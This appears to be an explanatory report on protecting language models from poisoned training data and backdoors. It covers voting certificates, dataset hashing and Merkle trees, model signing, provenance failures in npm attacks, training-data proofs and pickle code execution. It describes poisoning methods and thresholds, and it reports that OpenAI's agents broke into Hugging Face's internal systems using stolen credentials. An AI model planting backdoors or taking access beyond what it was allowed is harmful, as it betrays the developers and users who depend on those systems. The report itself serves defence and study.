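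A backdoor is a tendency, but it comes from a small number of documents, so removing all of them should prevent it. But a developer who fears poisoning lacks most of what made the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* successful. O'Brien and colleagues had thousands of examples of the text they wanted to remove and an existing test of whether they had succeeded. Missing a few documents probably wouldn't have mattered much either, since a model that has read a handful of virology papers still knows fairly little about virology. A backdoor, however, could survive if the developer missed a few hundred poisoned documents.

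The method would help most against an attacker whose subject is predictable. A developer that expects propaganda about a particular war could build a similar word list and classifier for it. But most text about a war is legitimate, and a model trained on none of it would be less useful, a tradeoff that hardly arises with weapons biology.

### What a guarantee would require

All of this evidence concerns particular kinds of text and particular filters, and a different attacker might do better. A real guarantee would cover every attacker who controls no more than a certain number of training examples, whatever those examples contain. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, showed how to provide one for classifiers, by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote:

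1. Compute a number from the content of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, adding a poisoned example does not move any other example to a different group. The poison can therefore affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of added or removed examples that the result can tolerate is about:

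(n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether an email is spam, and the result is 700 to 300. An attacker would need about 200 poisoned examples to change the answer, because each switched vote cuts the 400-vote lead by two. Levine and Feizi call this number a certificate. It holds however clever the attacker is, even if one poisoned example gives complete control over a model.

The developer does not need to start with a clean dataset. If the vote is 700 to 300 and the data contains fewer than about 200 poisoned examples, removing them all would not have changed the answer. This also works for backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, because the models vote on the input as it arrives, including any trigger. But each certificate applies to a single input, so a wide lead on an ordinary email does not show how the models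 would vote on the same email with a trigger in it.

The price is accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 training images:

| Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned examples tolerated for at least half of test images |
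|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23% | 45% | None |

Adding models raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but the actual certificates shrink if the models become too weak to agree. The method did far better on handwritten digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. With 3,000 models, it reached 93% accuracy on the digits and tolerated 509 changed training examples for at least half of the test images.

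Certifying an answer against the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor requires a lead of about 500 votes. The developer would therefore need to train more than 500 separate models even if they all agreed, and about 835 if a fifth of them voted for the runner-up.

There is not enough text to split a training set into many parts and train a large language model on each. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, split 501 ways, would give each model about 12 billion. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that suits a model with about 600 million weights, so the developer would have 501 small models instead of one with 32 billion weights. A vote among the small models makes their answers more stable, but it does not give them abilities that none of them has.

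The alternative would be to give every model its own full-size dataset. The datasets could not overlap, so the developer would need about 3 quadrillion tokens. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole internet holds 200 to 500 trillion. Training would also cost about 500 times as much, and so would every answer, because all the models have to vote on it.

A much more efficient guarantee of the same kind may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best training method needs n clean examples to get an input right, no defence with N examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. It would also explain why digit classifiers are easy to protect and language models are not. A developer who uses nearly all the good text available to train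 one model has an N/n close to one. The limit remains a conjecture, and a constant factor can matter a great deal in practice.

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to make voting among many models feasible. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-weight model on each group. The task was to choose the right software tool for a request. The median certificate was 249 examples, the maximum possible with 500 votes. The vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

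Training all 500 copies took less than two hours on one processor because each copy needed only a small adapter. But answering a single request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when one processor ran the copies in turn. Running them all at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Ghitu and Wicker also tried training only the last three layers of each copy. This made answers about six times faster but reduced the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

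Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one word can change everything that follows. Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify separately whether an answer is stable, meaning the attacker cannot change any of it, and whether it is valid, meaning the attacker cannot turn it into a particular harmful answer. In a second experiment, they trained 20 copies of each of three models on human preferences between answers. With the basic voting method, the guarantee of stability covered on average only about the first six tokens of an answer when one example was changed, and less than one token when nine were changed. Guarantees of validity held for longer, because they rule out only a specific harmful answer.

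Voting also helped against an attack far larger than these certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut it to 5.7%. This test result is encouraging but does not guarantee protection.

The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies in the tool experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from its web data would be in every copy, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer. Proving that fewer than 249 bad fine-tuning examples had not changed an answer therefore doesn't rule out that poisoned pretraining data did.

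### Smaller datasets for post-training

Post-training data is also much easier to inspect. At a minute per example, one person could read a fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 examples in about five months of full-time work, and a small team could do it in a few weeks. If 50 of those examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 62% chance of seeing at least one. If 250 documents were planted among Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents, the chance of seeing one in a random sample of 1,000 would be about 1 in 12,600. The reviewer would still have to recognise the poison.

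Each example in a small dataset has more influence than it would in a large one, and a larger share of the examples come from people the developer has chosen to trust. Developers hire contractors to write answers and judge which of two answers is better. They also reuse public datasets. Checking that a public dataset has not changed since its release would not help if its maker had poisoned it before then.

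Careful inspection can fail even when the dataset is small. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defences on fine-tuning data derived from a public set of 52,000 examples. A language-model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stopped standard poisons, but one kind of poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tried. Every example in the dataset was poisoned in the main tests, so the result is more relevant to a dishonest supplier than to a few bad examples in an otherwise honest collection. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also track where their data comes from and examine the model after training.

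## What records of origin show about data and models

Filters judge a document by what it contains, which helps little if a poisoned document looks ordinary. In that case, a record of the document's origin may help more. There are several kinds of provenance record, and each supports a different claim:

| Record | Claim | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | These bytes have not changed since someone computed the hash | Whoever supplied the hash |
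| Signature | The holder of this key vouched for these bytes | The key holder |
| Attestation | According to the signer, this process made this file | The signer and whoever controlled the process |
| Bill of materials | According to its author, these are the ingredients | Whoever wrote the list |

Suppose a public library fine-tunes Olmo 3 on 65,536 questions and answers about its collection, then publishes the dataset and the finished model. A second library wants to use them and has to decide how much to trust them.

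### Hashes and Merkle trees

The first library can run its dataset through SHA-256, a standard function that turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Nobody has published a practical way to construct another dataset with the same hash.

A single hash for the whole dataset shows that something changed but not what, and anyone who needs only one record has to download all of them to check it. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The library hashes each record separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one hash remains, called the Merkle root.

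An example with four records shows how this works. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so here the hash of a pair is the last two digits of 3 × (left hash) + 7 × (right hash). In the last column, someone has edited record 3, which changed its hash from 68 to 31.

| | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 41 | 41 |
| Record 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Record 3 | 68 | 31 |
| Record 4 | 26 | 26 |
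| Records 1 and 2 together | 42 | 42 |
| Records 3 and 4 together | 86 | 75 |
| Merkle root | 28 | 51 |

The edit changes every hash between record 3 and the root, and no others. Anyone who has both trees can start at the root and follow the hashes that differ until they reach the edited record. This toy function offers no security because an attacker could also alter record 4 to bring the root back to 28, which would be infeasible with SHA-256.

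The library's 65,536 records need 16 rounds of pairing. Editing one of them changes 17 of the tree's 131,071 hashes, including the root. Someone who trusts the root can check a single record using only 16 other hashes, which take up 512 bytes.

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes a tree like this for a dataset of about 9,600 traffic recordings. Each record's hash covers the recording and its label, and the training program stops if the root does not match. Labels matter because Dahme found that relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars made a small classifier misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy barely changed because trucks made up about 3% of the data.

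Checking those labels against the tree's root would reveal any change made after the publisher computed it. If a dishonest annotator changed the labels earlier, the publisher would have computed the root from the wrong labels, and the check would pass.

### Two ways to poison a web dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can change what a dataset delivers after its publisher has compiled it. One of the datasets studied, LAION-400M, lists captions and web addresses for about 400 million images but doesn't include the images themselves. Some of the domains had expired since the list was compiled, so anyone could buy one and serve different images to everybody who downloaded the dataset afterwards. The team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

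This is the "split-view" attack that the 2025 government guidance describes, and hashes are a good defence against it. The publisher records a hash of each image when compiling the list, and the person downloading the dataset discards any image that doesn't match. Some harmless images are lost too, because websites also resize and recompress images for legitimate reasons, which changes the hash.

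Carlini's team also studied Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles. Because the schedule is fairly predictable, an attacker can make a bad edit just before the copying program reaches an article. Volunteers may correct the live page minutes later, but the published copy keeps the bad version until the next one comes out. Checking a download against the publisher's hash won't reveal the edit, because the publisher computes the hash from the copy that already contains it.

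To counter this "frontrunning" attack, the team suggests that Wikipedia copy its articles in a random order or hold back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them.

Some dataset publishers now include hashes. DataComp, a collection of image addresses released in 2023, lists a SHA-256 hash for each image, and the download program img2dataset can reject images that do not match. Other publishers distribute the content itself, as Common Crawl does with web pages. Users of these copies are not affected by later changes to the original pages, but an attacker can still alter a page just before it is collected, which is called frontrunning.

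### Signing a model

Unlike a hash posted beside the model, a signature still protects users if an attacker takes over the library's page but does not have the library's secret key.

A model is usually a collection of files, including the weights, a configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, advises against signing each file separately. If the library did so, somebody could combine new weights with an old configuration, and both signatures would still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends the following procedure instead:

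1. The publisher computes a hash for every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest.
3. The user checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

A user can check only the files they need, which is convenient when a publisher offers the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this approach into a standard and a free tool. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the tool handles models of any size and format. The specification, which OpenSSF (2025) published two months later, puts the signature in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to alter or repackage the model.

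Publishers can sign models with their own key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. To use Sigstore, a publisher proves that it controls an existing account, and the service issues a certificate for a key that works for only a few minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a user checks such a signature against a known identity. A publisher that uses Sigstore doesn't have to guard a secret key for years, but anyone who took over its account could sign models in its name.

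CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could tamper with the weights before publication. It also recommends that users verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it. Whoever verifies the model has to know whose signature to expect, since an impostor's signature can also be valid.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had such a repository. The count is old, and it covers signatures on individual changes to a repository, not OpenSSF's signatures on whole models.

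Large companies have since begun signing models. NVIDIA uses OpenSSF's standard for the signed models in its catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has integrated the standard. These are only two of the hubs that distribute models.

### Attestations

The library's signature does not show how it made the model. For that, it can sign an attestation, which might contain this claim:

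*The training program with hash P, given the dataset with Merkle root R, produced the model with hash M.*

Many projects write claims about the origin of data and models with in-toto, a framework that creates a signed record for each step of a process. A project could have one record for cleaning a dataset and another for training a model on it. If the hash of the cleaned dataset matches the hash of the data used in training, nobody swapped the dataset between the two steps.

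Tan and colleagues say a training attestation for a language model might include data and code versions, software, training settings, hardware and logs. They propose that organisations check these claims automatically before admitting a model. Their system would allow the model, block it, or quarantine it if the evidence was incomplete. They have published a design and a plan for testing it, but no results.

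Attestations can also describe a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, but a model can contain a backdoor even if these claims are true.

The library could also lie by training on a different dataset and signing a statement that names the published one. The attestation would still pass every cryptographic check. CoSAI responds that users can stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim. This discourages organisations with a reputation to protect, but users can respond only after somebody discovers the lie.

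Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, try to prevent developers from lying about training by having a third party run it. The developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings to a platform, which trains the model with an approved program, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the result. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded and slowed training negligibly.

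Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because that code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, so the library could not use it to fine-tune Olmo 3. Users have to trust the platform's operator instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the operator is more trustworthy. Cryptographers are also working on proofs that require no trust in the developer.

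### Bills of materials and missing documentation

A bill of materials lists a model's ingredients in a form that software can read. The library's list would include Olmo 3, the question-and-answer dataset, their licences and the software it used. If the dataset was later found to be poisoned, an organisation with thousands of models could search its lists for every model that had used the dataset.

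A model's bill of materials is only as good as the information its publisher provides. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) found 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face and selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used an automatic tool to turn each model's page into a bill of materials. Every bill had the required basic fields, but details such as the model's limitations and safety risks were often missing.

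The basic fields, which received a perfect score, cover little more than the document's structure and the model's identity. The researchers created the lists themselves, so the study does not measure adoption. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe adoption as limited and cite a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with bills of materials for ordinary software. They also warn that developers write the documentation on model pages by hand, so a bill of materials drawn from those pages may repeat a developer's unverified claims.

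Licence records for datasets are also often missing or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites and that error rates exceeded 50%. Its next audit covered almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of their source content had restrictions on commercial use.

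The audits show how easily basic facts disappear when people copy and combine datasets. A wrong licence is a legal problem and no sign of poisoning, but if a dataset's page omits the licence terms of its sources, it may well omit who edited those sources too.

### Malicious software with valid provenance

Something harmful can still have a complete and truthful record of its origin. The clearest examples come from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, where attestations are already common.

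On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages belonging to TanStack, a popular collection of programming tools. They ran their own code inside TanStack's automated build system and used it to obtain the system's publishing credential. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, found that the attestations on these packages were indistinguishable from those on legitimate ones. The attestations listed the correct repository, release process and branch (a line of development within a repository), even though TanStack had not intended to build the malicious files.

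npm's built-in provenance meets only SLSA's Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build system and authenticated records. SLSA corrected some reports that the packages met Level 3, which also requires the system to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing signing keys. According to SLSA, a system that met those requirements would have blocked this route of attack.

Three weeks later, a password-stealing worm known as Miasma appeared in packages published under Red Hat's name. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages with more than 90 malicious versions. Because the attackers had used Red Hat's legitimate publishing process, the packages carried what Microsoft calls "authentic provenance signatures". Microsoft uses the word "forged" for the provenance that the worm generated as it spread to other packages, but not for the original signatures.

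Red Hat traced the attack to a GitHub account that the attackers had compromised through a malicious code editor extension. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that none of Red Hat's products contained the affected versions.

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) examines the provenance record for one malicious package in this case and finds that the build came from a temporary branch that had existed for about a second. Legitimate releases came from a protected main branch, where other developers had to review changes. The record correctly identified the temporary branch, but npm accepted the package anyway, and users who check provenance typically look only at the repository. BoostSecurity inferred npm's settings from what happened and published its analysis while still investigating, so some details may need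 correction.

Checking the branch would have exposed the Red Hat packages, but not the TanStack ones, whose branch was correct. The warning sign for TanStack was that both build runs that published malicious packages had ended in failure, which the attestation did not show. SLSA suggests alerting developers when a failed run publishes anything. The isolation that would have stopped the TanStack attack would probably not have stopped the other one, because the Red Hat attackers supplied their own build instructions through a real developer's account.

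JFrog's *Miasma Worm Returns to npm* describes malicious packages from another project, AsyncAPI, that also carried valid provenance. The attackers had again changed the project's repository and let its own release process publish the packages.

These packages were ordinary software, but a model would have the same problem. If someone added poisoned answers to the library's dataset before the library computed the Merkle root, the training attestation would contain the correct root for the poisoned dataset, its signature would be valid, and every hash would match.

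SLSA recommends that independent parties rebuild software from its source and compare the results, which can expose a corrupted build system. For a large language model, this means training the model again, which is much more expensive and does not always give identical weights. Retraining also would not reveal poison in the dataset, because the second run would use the same data.

Provenance is more useful once someone has discovered an attack. After npm removed the malicious Red Hat packages, their attestations remained in Sigstore's public log, where BoostSecurity could still see which branch the packages came from. Similarly, a record of the library's training data could help investigators find every model that used the poisoned answers.

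### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face raised a different concern because the attackers were inside the company that distributes the files. The attackers, which turned out to be OpenAI's agents, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud systems and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to The Record, OpenAI did not say how long its agent had access before anyone detected it.

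On 16 July, while its investigation was still under way, Hugging Face said it had "verified clean" its own software packages and container images, but for public models and datasets it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped and no sign that the attackers had written to its databases from the machines it examined. The same account points out that such findings do not prove that the attackers never had the ability to make changes.

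Most users of an unsigned model have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation. If the library had signed its model before uploading it, the second library could check the files against the signed manifest on its own, and could trust the result even if the attackers had controlled every machine at Hugging Face.

This works only if the attackers could not use the library's signing key or its Sigstore account. If Hugging Face held the key, someone who broke into the company might be able to sign a replacement.

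Model signing reduces the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model, but does not eliminate it "completely", as CoSAI claims. An attacker who controls a hub could delete the signature, and users who also accept unsigned models might not notice. The attacker could also offer an older model that the library had signed but later withdrawn because of a flaw. Users need to know that the library signs its models, refuse any that lack its signature, and check that they have the right version.

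### What authorities ask for

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued data security guidance with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The voluntary guidance recommends using hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and signatures to authenticate later revisions. It also recommends keeping a signed provenance database in which entries can be added but not deleted. Following this advice would help an organisation detect a changed file and trace its history.

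The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. They must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources. For data they collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

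The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out what went into a model. The template does not require hashes or a list of individual pages, so an outsider cannot use the summary to check whether a particular document was in the training data. The summary might reveal that a developer took a lot of text from a known propaganda site, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents could put them on a small site outside the top 10%.

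## Proving which data a model was trained on

The library's attestation names the dataset it used for fine-tuning, but the second library has only its word for this. If the second library wants evidence it can check for itself, it has to decide which of two claims it needs to test:

- **Inclusion:** the library trained the model on this dataset.
- **Exclusion:** the library trained the model on nothing else.

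For poisoning, proving that a model wasn't trained on other data matters more than proving that it was trained on the published data. Suppose the library used all 65,536 published examples and another 250 secret ones that planted a backdoor. Its claim to have used the published examples would be true, and testing those examples would only confirm it.

Exclusion is also harder to check than inclusion. An outsider can test for inclusion by taking a published example and looking for its effect on the model, but cannot test for a secret example without knowing what it is. Ruling out secret examples requires a complete account of the training, with known starting weights, the data for every step, and evidence that these steps and no others led to the released model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, treats exclusion as a separate problem.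 It gives the example of a developer who trains on privately collected data before genuinely training on the trust's data.

### Looking for traces of the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called the general problem "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives an auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints. The auditor must then decide whether training on that data produced the final weights.

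Their cheapest test relies on a side effect of training, which is that a model briefly predicts text it has just seen a little better than similar text it has not seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they calculate:

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

In an accurate transcript, this number should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the document, then gradually fall. If there is no jump, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data.

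The team tried this on a 124-million-weight model they trained themselves and on Pythia models of up to 1 billion weights. In the smaller model, testing 1% of the documents was enough to detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data in a stretch of training. This testing used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

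However, the test can confirm only that the declared documents were included, not that nothing else was. When the team secretly added documents to one stretch of training, memorisation of the declared documents looked normal, and the auditor could not know which other documents to test.

### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can also load a checkpoint, train it on the data listed for the next stretch of training, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Undeclared data would have produced different weights, so the auditor can detect it without knowing what it was. In tests by Choi and colleagues, re-running a stretch revealed undeclared computer code equal to 5% of that stretch's data.

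An auditor who repeats the training rarely gets exactly the same weights, even if the developer is honest, because computers round numbers as they add them. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded down, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that different processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and sometimes one processor does so on different runs. The auditor therefore has to tolerate small differences, which could hide a small change to the data.

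A dishonest developer might also search for an innocent-looking dataset that would produce the same final weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose using a hash of the whole dataset to determine both the random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character of the dataset afterwards would change both, so the checkpoints would no longer match the dataset.

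Repeating the whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor can check only a sample. Choi and colleagues accept that such a check will almost certainly miss a change to a few documents, and they list inserted backdoors among the things their method cannot detect.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make sampling cheaper by collecting evidence while the model trains. A recording program runs alongside the training software and follows these steps:

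1. Before each update, it records fingerprints of the weights, the batch of data and the optimizer state, which is the information that the training program carries over from earlier updates.
2. The training program updates the weights, and the recorder takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. A random draw, calculated from everything recorded so far, decides whether to repeat the update. On average, the recorder repeats one update in 100.
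4. When it repeats an update, it runs the declared program on the declared batch and compares the results.
5. It signs each record and links it to the previous one with a hash. Each update has to begin with the weights that the previous one produced.

The draw that decides whether an update is checked comes after the update, so a trainer cannot cheat only on the updates that will go unchecked. Each run also has a single-use number, and abandoning a run counts as failing it, so a trainer cannot quietly restart until the draws are favourable. Anyone who knows the starting weights can then follow the chain of records to the released model. Because the recorder has already done the computationally heavy repeats, this takes only one processor core and little memory.

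If a training record covers every update and the updates are honest, any text missing from it was not used in training. The record includes short hashes of overlapping passages from each batch, so an outsider can look up a particular passage. The protection is most complete when the developer publishes the training data, and more limited when only the weights are public.

How often a dishonest trainer gets caught depends mainly on the number of undeclared steps, meaning updates whose real data differed from the record. If the recorder repeats a fraction f of all steps at random, and k steps are undeclared, then:

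chance that all k steps escape ≈ (1 − f)^k

| Undeclared steps | Chance of catching at least one if 1% are repeated | If 10% are repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 34.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 250 | 91.9% | Over 99.99% |

If a trainer spread 250 secret documents over 250 training steps, repeating a random 1% of the steps would probably reveal at least one of them. But Souly and colleagues found that Pythia models learned to switch languages after only four fully poisoned batches. A 95% chance of catching at least one of four poisoned steps would require repeating about 53% of the training.

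Liu and Sharma say that detection is nearly certain "at any amounts that would constitute meaningful poisoning". But in their tests they spread the undeclared data evenly through training, which gave the recorder many chances to find it. The claim does not hold for a backdoor that can be planted in a few training steps.

The formula also assumes that repeating an undeclared step always exposes it. Liu and Sharma prove a weaker guarantee, because the fingerprint does not fully determine the weights and a trainer might design a change to the weights that leaves the fingerprint intact. They tried this on a 100-million-weight model, and the fingerprint detected every attempt they report.

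Recording added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2.02 billion weights. These figures come from a favourable setup, in which two processors shared the work and the recorder could copy data while they waited for each other. The larger Olmo 3 model has about 16 times as many weights, and nobody has reported using the method at that scale.

A certificate covers only the training that begins from the starting weights. If the developer trains from scratch, those weights are random numbers. But the library started from Olmo 3, so its certificate would not rule out a backdoor already in that model.

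The method also depends on a recorder that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make it hard to alter or copy, and they assume the trainer cannot get around this. They asked an AI agent to forge a certificate, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that a company with skilled engineers and months to work would also fail. The system has not had a full professional security audit.

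### Zero-knowledge proofs

For stronger assurance, Liu and Sharma suggest replacing the disguised code with a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly. Other researchers apply such proofs to the training itself. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. For a training step, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the data and the weights. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the content without revealing it.
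2. Software rewrites the training step as equations between whole numbers, including every intermediate result.
3. The software turns these equations into claims about polynomials and tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are 10⁷⁶ points to choose from, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10⁷⁰ chance of passing one such test.
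4. The verifier checks that the results match the commitments, without seeing the data or weights.

A developer could prove every training step from public starting weights to the released model. This would show, without any sampling, that the model was trained on no other data, and the developer could not hide even four undeclared steps.

Proving training this way takes a lot of time and memory. *zkDL* (2023), which introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training, took just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, according to Liu and Sharma. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a newer system, VeriLoRA, works on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It takes two to four minutes to prove one fine-tuning step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though only a small adapter changes.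 The proof must cover every intermediate value, which takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a 7-billion-weight model. The software fits this onto one graphics processor by handling one layer at a time.

These proving times might be acceptable for a small project. If the library processed its examples in batches of 64, it would need 1,024 steps. At two to four minutes each, the proofs would take one and a half to three days, assuming that batches of this size take no longer to prove than those in the tests. At the same ratio, however, proving a month of pretraining would take more than 80 years on the same hardware. Allen and colleagues describe proofs of training as prototypes and consider them much harder than proofs that a finished model produced a particular answer.

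Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, aim to prove that a model came from public starting weights, a declared training program and a committed dataset. This is close to what the second library needs. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and they combine the proofs into one that a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, which makes this speed hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

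A proof can take less computation if it leaves out the training steps. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), a trusted authority such as a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset. A company fine-tunes a model on the dataset and calculates a number from the signed description and the resulting change in the weights. It then proves that the signature is valid and the calculation is correct. The paper reports a test on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples, but gives the time to generate a proof as about 1.5 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another.

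Namazi and colleagues say this guarantees that the model could not have reached its final state without exposure to the approved data. The equations they describe do not support that, because the company could make the same calculation for any change in the weights, whatever data caused it. The proof links a model to a signed description, but it does not show that the dataset produced the model or that the company used nothing else.

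*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs covering the training steps hide the data and the weights but reveal the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which calculation the proof is about. Some developers regard that procedure as a trade secret.

### When the declared data is poisoned

All these methods are meant to catch a developer who lies about how a model was trained, and they may also catch an intruder who tampers with the training. Like a truthful attestation, they offer no protection if the declared dataset was already poisoned.

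*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for verifying training with hashes, acknowledged that its approach "only guarantees that the data provided were actually used". Stronger cryptography does not remove this limit. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that software can prove that a report of rain in New York came from a particular website, but not that it is raining there.

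A proof is still useful to anyone searching for poison, because it ensures that they are searching the dataset the model was trained on. But a zero-knowledge proof keeps that dataset private, so the developer would also have to show the data to an auditor, who could check it against the published commitment.

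## Why opening a pickled model file can run code

Opening a pickled model file can run code on the user's computer before the model is even used, so the file can be unsafe even with perfect proof of how the model was trained. The official documentation for Python's *pickle* module includes this warning near the top: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." The danger comes from the format's design rather than a bug, so an ordinary update could not fix it.

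### A file that rebuilds an object

Python keeps numbers, lists and whole neural networks in memory as objects. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding an object, rather than describing the finished object. A small interpreter inside Python carries out these steps in order. It keeps its working results on a stack, a pile of items where each instruction can put something on top or take something off.

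A recent version of Python stores the fraction 3/4 roughly like this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add the text "fractions" | "fractions" |
| Add the text "Fraction" | "fractions", "Fraction" |
| Take off both texts and fetch the function they name | fraction-making function |
| Add the number 3 | fraction-making function, 3 |
| Add the number 4 | fraction-making function, 3, 4 |
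| Bundle the two numbers together | fraction-making function, (3, 4) |
| Take off both items and call the function with these numbers | the fraction 3/4 |
| Take off the fraction, hand it to the user's program and stop | empty |

The text "fractions" names a module, which is a file of Python code, and "Fraction" names something inside that module. The pickle contains these names but none of the code, so the interpreter looks for the code on the machine that opens the file.

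Python also pickles only the name of a class, which is the code that defines a kind of object. This is deliberate, so that a developer can fix a bug in the class and still open files saved before the fix.

Model files work in much the same way. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) lists the instructions for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The interpreter fetches the network's class by name, makes an empty object of that class, and fills in the saved values, one of which records that the network is in training mode.

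The pickle format does not limit a file to functions that build objects. By default, the interpreter fetches any function the file names and calls it with the values the file supplies. Python comes with functions for deleting files and starting other programs, so an attacker can do damage with code that is already on the victim's machine. The model may still work normally afterwards, leaving the user no reason to suspect an attack.

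### Why Python can't just refuse to call functions

Python cannot restore some objects without running code. One example in the documentation is an object that reads a text file line by line. Python can't store an open file in a pickle, so the object saves the file's name and the current line number. When Python loads the pickle, the object's code reopens the file and reads forward to the saved line.

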